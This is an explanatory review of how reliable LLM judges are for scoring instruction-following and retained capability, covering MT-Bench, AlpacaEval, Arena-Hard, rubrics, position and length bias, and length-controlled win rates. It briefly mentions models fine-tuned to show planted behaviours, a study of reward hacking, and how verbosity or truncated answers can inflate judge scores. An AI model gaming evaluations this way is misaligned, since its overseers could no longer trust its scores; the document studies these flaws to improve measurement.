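# How reliable LLM judges are for measuring instruction-following and retained capability

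## What an LLM judge is and what its scores are used for

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare the answers of other models. The model whose answers it scores is the judged model. The practice took hold in 2023 with the spread of chat assistants, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for evaluating open-ended text. Researchers publish judge scores to support two different claims: that a model follows instructions well, and that a model still has its earlier abilities after being fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered.

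Older tests of language models mostly used questions with an answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but a request to write a travel post or explain fiscal policy has no key. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count the phrases an answer shares with a reference text, but two good travel posts may share very few. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of LLM judges, considered these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. Newer metrics that compare meaning instead of wording still rely on references, and according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover all the valid answers.

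That leaves human raters, whose work Zheng and colleagues call the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". According to the documentation for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, a thousand comparisons by crowdworkers cost $300 and took a little over ten hours. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same work for $13.60 in about 24 minutes, and a smaller open model did it for 40 cents.

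Besides reducing cost, Zheng and colleagues wanted to measure what users liked about chat assistants. They had noticed that users strongly preferred these assistants to the raw models they were built on, even though the two scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. LLM judges therefore began as predictors of human preference, which is related to ability but not the same thing.

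### One prompt, from question to average

For one question in MT-Bench, a test built by Zheng and colleagues, a model must write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii and then, in a follow-up, rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A script inserts the questions and answers into a template for the LLM judge. The judge is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format so that a program can extract it.

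Suppose the judge gives the post an 8 and the rewrite a 3, because half the rewrite's sentences begin with "The". Both scores go into an average of 160 grades. A flawless rewrite that earned a 9 would have raised that average by 6/160, or less than 0.04 of a point. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether a model writes dull prose or ignores instructions.

A grade like this, given to one answer on its own, is called a pointwise score. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better, or declares a tie. Often one answer comes from a fixed baseline model, and the other model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. Zheng and colleagues note that if every model is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise grading needs fewer judgments,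 but it can miss subtle differences between answers, and they expected its absolute scores to shift more when the judge model changes.

Judges may also receive a rubric, a set of written criteria that define each grade or list points to check. The MT-Bench template barely has one, because it lists desirable qualities but leaves the judge to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a fuller rubric, with five criteria and a description for each of five bands on a 0–100 scale.

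A few lines of code could check the letter-A instruction, so it did not strictly need a judge. Some benchmarks consist entirely of instructions that code can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) cites one of these, IFEval, whose programs test answers for length, keywords and format. Programs like these can't determine whether the Hawaii post is engaging.

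### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench, a benchmark that appears often in the literature, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. An LLM judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the mean of its 160 grades.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its makers chose to represent what people typed into the web demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The judge compares each of a model's answers with a baseline model's answer. The model's score is its win rate, where 50% means it did as well as the baseline.

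*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. An automated pipeline picked them from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. An LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 requests for creative writing.

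MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are all still in use in 2026, more for research experiments than for ranking the strongest systems. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports MT-Bench grades alongside AlpacaEval win rates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) both use the second version of Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval's public leaderboard is the most out of date of the three. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, it was last updated on 27 December 2024, so it omits every frontier model released since. The entry also says that the toolkit later gained a newer judge, whose results are not comparable with the published ones.

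### Measuring a level and detecting a loss

Researchers who measure how well a model follows instructions need a scale that readers can interpret. Zheng and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores of 6.39 for the chatbot Vicuna-13B and 8.99 for GPT-4. Such scores are informative only if the reader knows what sort of answer earns a 6 and a different judge would have given similar scores. Scores often change with the judge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a company's in-house test in which three additional judges scored the same set of stored answers. The absolute scores changed, but the deployed model came first under every judge, and the same three models took the top places. On such evidence, a claim that one model does better than another can hold when the judge changes, but a claim that a model has reached some level of competence needs more evidence than its score.

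The other use is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, compression, unlearning or another change. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) is a recent example that studies model organisms, which are language models that researchers fine-tune to show some odd behaviour so that others can test whether their tools detect it. Wang and colleagues suspected that this training caused unintended damage, so they divided each organism's MT-Bench score by the original model's score. In one published family, the organisms kept on average 85.7% of the original score. In another family, two organisms each showed the planted behaviour in 71% of cases, but one of them had begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation.

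When researchers compare a model before and after a change, it matters less what a score of 6 means. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, the difference between the two models' scores is still correct, though the ratio is not. Researchers need a judge whose scores fall when the answers get worse. A judge that lacks this property is harder to notice here than in a ranking of twenty unrelated models, where the scores bunch together and people see that the test does not discriminate. Two nearly equal scores before and after a change are the result the researchers hoped for, so they have less reason to suspect the judge.

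A small test can also hide a loss. Li and colleagues treat separability, the power to tell models apart, as distinct from agreement with human preference, and they mention checkpoints from a single training run as a case where it matters. For 20 leading models, they measured the share of pairs whose scores had confidence intervals that did not overlap. It was 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Even Arena-Hard is small for fine distinctions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to show, at conventional statistical thresholds, that one model is slightly better than another when the judge has compared both with a baseline. If the better model comes out ahead on 55% of the prompts where the two results differ, the test needs 617 such prompts. Because both models get the same result on many prompts, the total needed is roughly 1,000 to 1,400, depending on the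 baseline, which is more than the 750 in Arena-Hard 2.0.

MT-Bench can detect severe damage, like the repetition that Wang and colleagues found. But if a model's score doesn't visibly drop on the benchmark's 80 questions, that is weak evidence that the model has lost nothing.

### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Papers that call a judge reliable may mean any of three things. Repeatability means the judge gives the same grade when it sees the same answer twice. Agreement means its verdicts match those of human raters. Validity means its grades track the ability named in the claim and don't change when something else does. Papers use different terms for these. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) distinguishes "intrinsic consistency" from "human alignment", while *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures "judgment validity"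 by accuracy and statistics of agreement with existing labels, which is agreement as defined here.

AlpacaEval's documentation shows that a judge can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another. One of the judges it compares is a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule is perfectly repeatable, and on individual answers it matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human matched against the majority of the others and 69.2% for the GPT-4 judge. It did much worse at ranking whole models, where its correlation with the human ranking was 0.27, though the documentation warns against relying on that figure because the comparison included only nine models.

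Tiwari tested whether LLM judges that grade consistently also agree with people. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 answers three times. LLaMA gave the same grade all three times to 97.3% of the answers and Qwen to 92.3%, but their grades correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The study is small and has a single author, and every answer came from an obsolete GPT-2 model, so we can't infer much from these correlations about the judges behind well-known benchmarks. They do show that checking whether a judge repeats its grades is no substitute for comparing those grades with people's.

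Agreement between LLM judges doesn't establish that their scores match human judgment. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, found that three current models agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. On comprehensiveness, the agreement coefficient was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the humans. Each judge's correlation with the human average was between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern distinct from the humans'. That may be right, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is noisy, and noise alone would lower those correlations.

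According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), researchers typically assess the validity of judges by their alignment with human judgments. Zheng and colleagues' results show why that falls short. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a raw language model, on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. People would very likely have agreed with the judge, because the fine-tuned model did give better replies, but the MT-Bench score would have been badly misleading as a measure of knowledge. The larger raw model, LLaMA-13B, scored slightly below the raw 7B model on MT-Bench but almost 12 points above it on MMLU. A judge's score therefore has to be validated for the specific claim it is used to support. Wang and colleagues accordingly use MT-Bench to measure chat quality and MMLU to measure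 knowledge.

Testing a judge's validity directly requires changing the thing it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, for the question of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to claims. Some edits altered only register and didn't affect the correct verdict. Others, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population, changed the correct verdict, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. The researchers then ran seven judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the register edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits and changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Chen and colleagues also found that a predictor using only surface features could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so high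 agreement with those votes is weaker evidence of a judge's validity than it may seem.

The 31.9% figure applies to tiny edits to scientific claims, not to chat answers from a compressed model, where the damage may be much cruder. But researchers can use the same procedure there. Before concluding from equal scores that a modified model has kept an ability, they can deliberately spoil some of the original model's answers in the way they fear the modification might have, and check whether the judge's grades go down.

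## How a judge turns a response into a number

Researchers choose most of the steps that turn an answer into a judge's grade, and those steps partly determine whether grades fall when answers get worse.

### From the prompt to the average

The prompt has to contain everything the judge needs. In a test like MT-Bench, that includes the first turn, because the second question refers back to it. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns into separate prompts, the judge had trouble locating the assistant's earlier answer, and in one case GPT-4 judged wrongly because it referred to the wrong text. Showing the whole conversation in one prompt and asking the judge to focus on the second question largely solved this.

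The judge writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks either the most probable one or one at random, weighted by probability. The grade comes from one such pick. The MT-Bench prompt asks for a short explanation first, so the probabilities of the possible grades depend partly on that explanation. Some prompts, such as the one in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), ask for the scores on the first line and the explanation below, so the explanation can't influence the scores and shouldn't be read as the reason for them.

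A program then looks for a grade in the required format, and some replies don't have one. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, up to 3.8% of the replies from the two weaker judges were malformed, though none of GPT-4's were. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, try each judgment up to three times and leave the answer out of the score if all three fail. Random failures don't bias the average, but if garbled answers are more likely to produce malformed verdicts, the average loses some of the worst answers. It therefore helps to know how many answers a paper dropped.

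### Weighting the possible grades

Picking a single grade throws away most of what the model computed. Suppose a judge grades two answers on a scale from 1 to 10, with these probabilities:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most probable grade | Weighted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 20% | 50% | 30% | 8 | 8.1 |
| Second answer | 45% | 50% | 5% | 8 | 7.6 |

Both answers get an 8 if the program takes the most probable grade. The weighted grade multiplies each possible grade *s* by its probability *p(s)* and adds up the results:

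score = Σ *p(s)* × *s*

This gives 0.20 × 7 + 0.50 × 8 + 0.30 × 9 = 8.1 for the first answer, half a point more than for the second.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *G-EVAL* to address two problems with single grades. On some tasks one grade dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many answers tied. The paper tested the method on news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It measured agreement with those ratings by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Weighting raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. By Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, GPT-4's unweighted grades did better, at 0.446 against 0.418. The paper attributes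 this to the many ties, which it says inflate tau.

Later results favour weighting more clearly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the judge's distribution consistently beat the most probable grade in both pairwise comparisons and pointwise grading. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found the same in most of their usable runs with small open models.

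The same idea works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which gives a continuous score instead of a sampled "yes" or "no".

Researchers can't always get the probabilities. GPT-4 did not output them in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 grades for each summary and used their frequencies instead. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a scale from 1 to 5, but a longer scale could lose some grades if the judge spread its probability over more than 20 of them. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, GPT-4o grades how well answers adhere to human values from 0 to 100, and the grades are weighted by probability. Some probability may also go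 to tokens that aren't grades, so the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by the total probability of the permitted grades. Without that division, if a tenth of the probability went to other words, the first answer in the table would score 7.3 instead of 8.1.

Weighting helps less when the judge reasons before it grades. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one grade, so the mean and the most probable grade are nearly the same. Removing the reasoning spread the probability out and often improved the results. *G-EVAL* uses "chain-of-thoughts" to mean a list of evaluation steps that the model writes once for the whole task. The judge then fills in a form with only a grade, without reasoning in writing about the particular summary. The gain that *G-EVAL* credits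 to these steps, a rise in GPT-4's correlation from 0.500 to 0.514, therefore may not conflict with the finding about written reasoning. Researchers who use steps like these should proofread them, because in the paper's own diagram one step calls for a coherence grade from 1 to 10 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Giving each grade a meaning

If the prompt doesn't define the grades, what counts as a 6 depends on the judge model's training. The most direct way to calibrate the scale is to write down what each grade means. The rubric in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) does this by adding up points. An answer earns one point if it is relevant and gives some information, a second if it addresses a substantial part of the question, a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way, and so on up to five. A reader who sees a 2 then knows roughly what was wrong with the answer.

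Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *RAVEL* how a judge's prompt affects its agreement with human annotators. The judge, GPT-5.2, graded writing on four tasks: filling a gap in a text, editing a draft, expanding an outline, and writing a whole piece from an instruction. Thirty-six annotators with backgrounds in writing also graded outputs for 50 instructions per task, and the researchers measured how often they and the judge preferred the same one of two outputs. With the full prompt, they agreed 88–92% of the time, depending on the task. Agreement fell to 72–78% without the rubric, and to 76–82% without a separate list of traits. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each is based on only 50 pairs. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but removing the rubric lowered agreement by at least 10 points on every task, which chance is unlikely to explain.

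Researchers can also show the judge sample answers with the grades they deserve. The closest measured effect comes from pairwise comparison, where Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt, one for each possible verdict. With the samples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. They still left the samples out of their default prompt because the longer prompts cost four times as much and might introduce new biases. GPT-4 had also written the sample judgments, so the samples could make its verdicts more consistent without bringing them closer to a human standard.

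Counting how often a judge gives each grade is useful with any prompt. A judge that gives 7, 8 or 9 to nearly every answer is effectively using a three-point scale, even if the prompt offers ten points.

Offering more grades doesn't reliably fix this. Liu, James and colleagues tested scales from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 on 30 combinations of a judge and a dataset, and each scale gave the best correlation with human labels at least once. Five equally good scales would each win about six times by chance, so this result is weak evidence that the choice of scale matters. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers chose the scale and the way of extracting the grade on one part of the data, then tried them on another. The chosen settings beat a fixed scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so at least some of the differences carry over to new answers. All the judges in the main pool were small, with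 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger judges may be less sensitive to the choice.

### Reference answers

A judge may also receive a reference answer, and in *RAVEL* this affected agreement with the annotators more than anything else in the prompt. Removing it lowered agreement by 25.5 points on average, compared with 14.5 for the rubric and 11 for the traits. Without the reference, agreement fell from 88% to 72% for filling gaps, from 88% to 64% for expanding outlines, from 90% to 64% for editing, and from 92% to 56% for writing a whole piece, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With only 50 pairs, the difference between removing the reference and removing the rubric is too small to interpret for the gap-filling task.

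Such a large effect is surprising for writing, where many different texts could be good. The effect may be partly due to how Feng and colleagues built the test. They started from professional texts and worked backwards to instructions that each text would satisfy, so every reference fits its instruction unusually well. A reference written for an existing prompt might help less.

The benefit of a reference answer is easier to understand for mathematics. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a question asks for the total price of some books, which is $280. GPT-4 answered correctly on its own, but when judging between answers of $115 and $295, it chose $295 and explained that 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295. In a test of ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before judging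 reduced this to 6, but in many cases its solution repeated the mistake in the answers it was judging. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, where it couldn't see the other answers, and pasted that solution into the prompt as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3. The test is tiny, but it shows that a judge can fail to apply knowledge it has, and that the reference doesn't have to come from a better model.

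References also change what the grade measures. In *DISTILLLENS*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) adapted the MT-Bench prompts so that GPT-4o-mini would estimate how close each answer is in meaning to a ground-truth text. Under such a prompt, a good answer that takes a different approach could lose marks, which could matter a great deal for a travel post but matters little for arithmetic.

### Bunching, ceilings and unequal steps

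Even with a good prompt, strong models tend to get similar grades. On the outline task in *RAVEL*, six leading models scored between 7.75 and 7.89, while the weakest of the 14 models scored 3.64, so the judge could clearly separate weak writing from strong. On the gap-filling task, the same six models ranged from 3.99 to 4.53, almost four times as wide a spread. We can't tell from the averages alone whether the six are equally good at expanding outlines or the judge gives nearly the same grade to any competent essay.

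MT-Bench scores can't go above 10, and GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 in 2023. If the grades were whole numbers, an average that high means at least about half of them were 9s or 10s. A later model, however much better, could gain at most 1.01 points overall, and nothing on questions where GPT-4 already had a 10. Two models that both write excellent answers will therefore get similar scores even if people would easily tell them apart. The limit can also hide a loss, because answers that are better than a 10 requires can get somewhat worse before the grade changes.

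Averaging scores treats every step on the scale as equally large, but a rubric doesn't guarantee that they are. A model that moves from 4 to 5 on a question gains as much as one that moves from 8 to 9, yet the first step might mean that an answer has become relevant and the second that its prose has improved slightly. Treating these steps as equal can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model gets two 8s and another gets a 9 and a 6. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7.5. But if the answer that got a 9 deserved a 12 on a scale with equal steps, the second model would average 9 and win, even though the judge's ranking of the individual answers would be the same.

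Weighted grades also assume that the steps between grades are equal, because they average over the possible grades for a single answer. The correlations in *G-EVAL* and *JudgeMoE* don't test this assumption, because Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. A judge could achieve a perfect correlation however uneven the steps were. When a paper reports that a model improved by half a point, a count of each grade before and after would show more clearly than the average where on the scale the improvement occurred.

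### Variation between runs

If the software draws tokens at random, the same answer can get a different grade each time. For the first answer in the table above, the drawn grade has a standard deviation of 0.7, which is large enough to matter when someone draws conclusions from individual answers. Random variation in the judge is usually a minor concern for a benchmark average, because the average of 160 grades that vary independently by this amount would have a standard deviation of only 0.7/√160, or about 0.06. The variation may well be smaller in practice, since the two small judges in Tiwari's study repeated their grades on more than nine answers in ten.

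Always taking the most probable token, as Liu, Iter and colleagues did for GPT-3.5, makes the grades more repeatable but doesn't change the probability the judge assigns to each grade. The second answer in the table would get an 8 every time, but the probabilities of 7 and 8 are so close that a small change to the prompt could turn all those 8s into 7s.

The judged model's answers vary too, and grading one stored set of answers repeatedly doesn't measure this variation. Zheng, Yu and colleagues generate three answers to each prompt and average the scores, while Dhakal and colleagues average over five runs with different random seeds.

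More runs can't remove an error caused by the prompt, because every run uses the same prompt. The size of such errors depends heavily on the judge. Zheng and colleagues changed the names for the two assistants in their pairwise prompt and checked how often each judge gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places. The new names raised the rate of consistent verdicts from 23.8% to 56.2% for Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, but only from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.

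### Position bias

Those low percentages reflect position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. It cited coverage of dress code and language when one answer came first, and of forms of address and eye contact when the other did. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

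To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then asked the judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. If two equally good models gave answers this similar, the model always shown first would win about 62.5% of the comparisons. It would get half of the consistent verdicts and all of those that favoured the first position. This is close to a worst case, because the answers were so alike that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart, and the paper reports that the bias is less prominent in some other cases. But answers from a model before and after a light modification may be just as alike.

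The remedy for position bias is to judge each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and, for answers as similar as these, turns about a third of the verdicts into ties. Randomizing the order instead takes only one judgment per comparison. Individual verdicts are still biased, but over many prompts the bias favors both models about equally.

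Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, still list position bias among the main faults of current judges, along with sensitivity to length and contradictions between pointwise and pairwise verdicts on the same answers. They trained a judge with one stage that rewarded it when the two kinds of verdict matched. Leaving out that stage lowered the judge's agreement with human labels on one test set from 76.8% to 74.5%, so training for consistency seems to have improved accuracy a little.

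Pointwise grading avoids position bias because the judge sees only one answer, but it produces more ties. Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's pointwise grades into pairwise verdicts and compared them with its direct comparisons. On the first turn, the two methods agreed in 70% of cases when ties counted, and in 97% when both picked a winner. Most of the disagreement for GPT-4 therefore came from cases where only one method called a tie.

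### Replacing the judge

All of these properties belong to a particular judge model with a particular prompt, and the model may not remain available. In September 2026, Zheng, Yu and colleagues wanted to use four instruction-following benchmarks that depend on LLM judges. Three of them, ComplexBench, InfoBench and FollowBench, had originally specified two GPT-4 versions that OpenAI had since deprecated, so the researchers switched to GPT-5.4-mini for those three. The fourth benchmark's judge, a version of GPT-4o, was still active.

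They kept the official prompts and scored every model with the same replacement judges, so their comparisons between models remain fair. Their scores can't be compared with older published results on those three benchmarks, because a difference could come from the models or from the judges. The MT-Bench paper used one of the deprecated versions to produce its sample judgments, and warned in an appendix that future versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce them.

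The same problem arises when researchers track one model over time. Suppose the original model scored 6.4 under the old judge and a modified version scores 6.0 under the new one. The model may have become worse, or the new judge may be stricter. If the researchers kept the original model's answers, they can have the new judge grade both sets and compare the scores. If they still have access to both judges, they can also have both grade the same answers, and any difference beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the judges. Subtracting that difference from later scores is risky, however, because the new judge may be stricter with weak answers and more generous with strong ones.

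Researchers can avoid being forced to replace a judge by using one whose weights they can download and keep, like the small models in *JudgeMoE*. They still have to check that it grades well enough to support their claim.

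## Anchoring scores to a baseline model

Because a raw grade depends on the judge and the prompt, researchers often have the same judge grade a familiar baseline model on the same prompts. A judge that is strict with one model will usually be strict with the other. The result is a comparison, such as "slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo", which is useful only to readers who know roughly how good GPT-4 Turbo is.

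### Ratios of grades

The simplest comparison keeps the pointwise grades and divides one total by the other:

ratio = 100% × (sum of the judged model's grades) / (sum of the baseline model's grades)

A model's total score can be expressed as a percentage of the baseline's total, so a model that matches the baseline gets 100%. Vicuna's developers used a ratio like this in 2023, when they announced a chatbot with 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

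A grading scale has no natural zero, so a score ratio of 80% doesn't mean that a model is four-fifths as capable as the baseline. If the judged model averages 6.4 and the baseline 8.0, the ratio is 80%. A judge one point more generous to both would make it 7.4/9.0, or 82%, and a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10 would make it 5.4/7.0, or 77%. Only a ratio of 100% is unaffected by these shifts, because equal scores stay equal.

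### Win rates

AlpacaEval replaces the grades with pairwise comparisons. Dubois and colleagues define its score as:

win rate = 100% × average of *f(x)* over all prompts *x*

Here *f(x)* is the judge's probability, between 0 and 1, of preferring the judged model's answer. Benchmarks that use plain verdicts count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With either method, swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%, and a baseline compared with itself scores 50%.

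A model can score 50% against a baseline without being equally good at everything. If a test has equal numbers of writing and coding prompts, a model that wins every writing prompt and loses every coding prompt will score 50%. This matters when the baseline is the original version of a modified model, because the overall win rate could hide a serious loss in one area and a gain in another. Separate win rates for each category would reveal both changes.

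### Bradley-Terry ratings

When models have met several different opponents, their win rates aren't directly comparable, since some had harder opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, handles this by giving each model a rating. If A has rating *a* and B has rating *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Software finds the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter. A model's predicted chance of winning a comparison is 50% against an equally rated model, 73% with a lead of 1, and 95% with a lead of 3. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same differences on a wider scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

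Arena-Hard compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In the first version, Li and colleagues had the judge write its own solution to each prompt, then compare the two answers on a five-point scale ranging from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It judged each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model, and heavy losses lowered a model's score more than narrow ones. They fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to all the verdicts, converted the ratings into win rates against the baseline, and resampled the verdicts to get confidence intervals.

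Bradley-Terry ratings add little information on Arena-Hard. The benchmark compares each model only with the baseline, so a model's rating depends only on its own results against the baseline. Converting that rating back into a win rate gives the original win rate, apart from the effect of the extra weight on strong verdicts. Bradley-Terry ratings add information when each model is compared with many others, as on Chatbot Arena.

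### WildBench's three baselines

WildBench, a 2024 benchmark built from real users' requests, compares each model with three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. The judge rates each answer as much better (1), slightly better (0.5), about equal (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1) than the baseline's. The score is the average of these values times 100, so parity is 0 instead of 50.

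The strong baseline helps separate strong models, and the weak one does the same for weak models. But an average of 0 across the three scores does not mean parity with any particular model, because a model could reach it by losing to GPT-4 Turbo about as heavily as it beats Llama 2. The three separate scores are more useful than their average for claims about a level of ability.

### Why longer answers win

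These comparisons assume that the judge treats both models alike, but a difference in response length can bias it. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "Answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect on Arena-Hard, where asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, putting it above the baseline.

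Judges don't reward length as such, however. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, repeated each of GPT-4's answers three times, and these tripled answers won less than half the time against the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse. The researchers therefore divide quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Longer answers usually contain more information, and the more informative answers won when their other qualities weren't deliberately damaged. The experiments show that both parts affect the win rate, but they don't establish the paper's assumption that the two add up.

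If longer answers win because they contain more, at least some of the preference for them may be justified. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't control for length because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed. They began controlling for it after the leaderboard became popular and model developers could raise their scores by making models more verbose.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

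AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length with a regression. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the judged model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They model the judge's preference on each prompt as:

P(judged model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), turns any number into a probability, and 0 into 50%. The three terms are:

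- **Model:** θ(judged) − θ(baseline), the general difference between the two models.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation). The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a few hundred extra words matter, but another few hundred on top of them matter much less.
- **Instruction:** (ψ(judged) − ψ(baseline)) × γ(*x*), where γ(*x*) is the difficulty of prompt *x* for the baseline.

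The difficulty of each prompt is estimated once, from all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change anyone else's score. The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100% × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

Suppose that on one prompt the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0, φ is 0.8 and the tanh of the length difference is 0.6. The length term is then 0.48, and the predicted probability of a win is logistic(0.08), or 52%. Removing the length term lowers the probability to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seemed to match the baseline only because it wrote more.

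The correction keeps parity at 50% and makes scores much harder to change with a prompt about length:

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, raw win rate | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |

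It also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model with long answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The new ranking agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

The method can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This adjustment raised the score from a raw win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

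Honest scores can also be unreliable when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. The regression then has few answers of equal length to learn from, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The regression also uses a single φ for each model, which gives 200 extra words the same weight in a reply to a yes-or-no question as in a travel guide.

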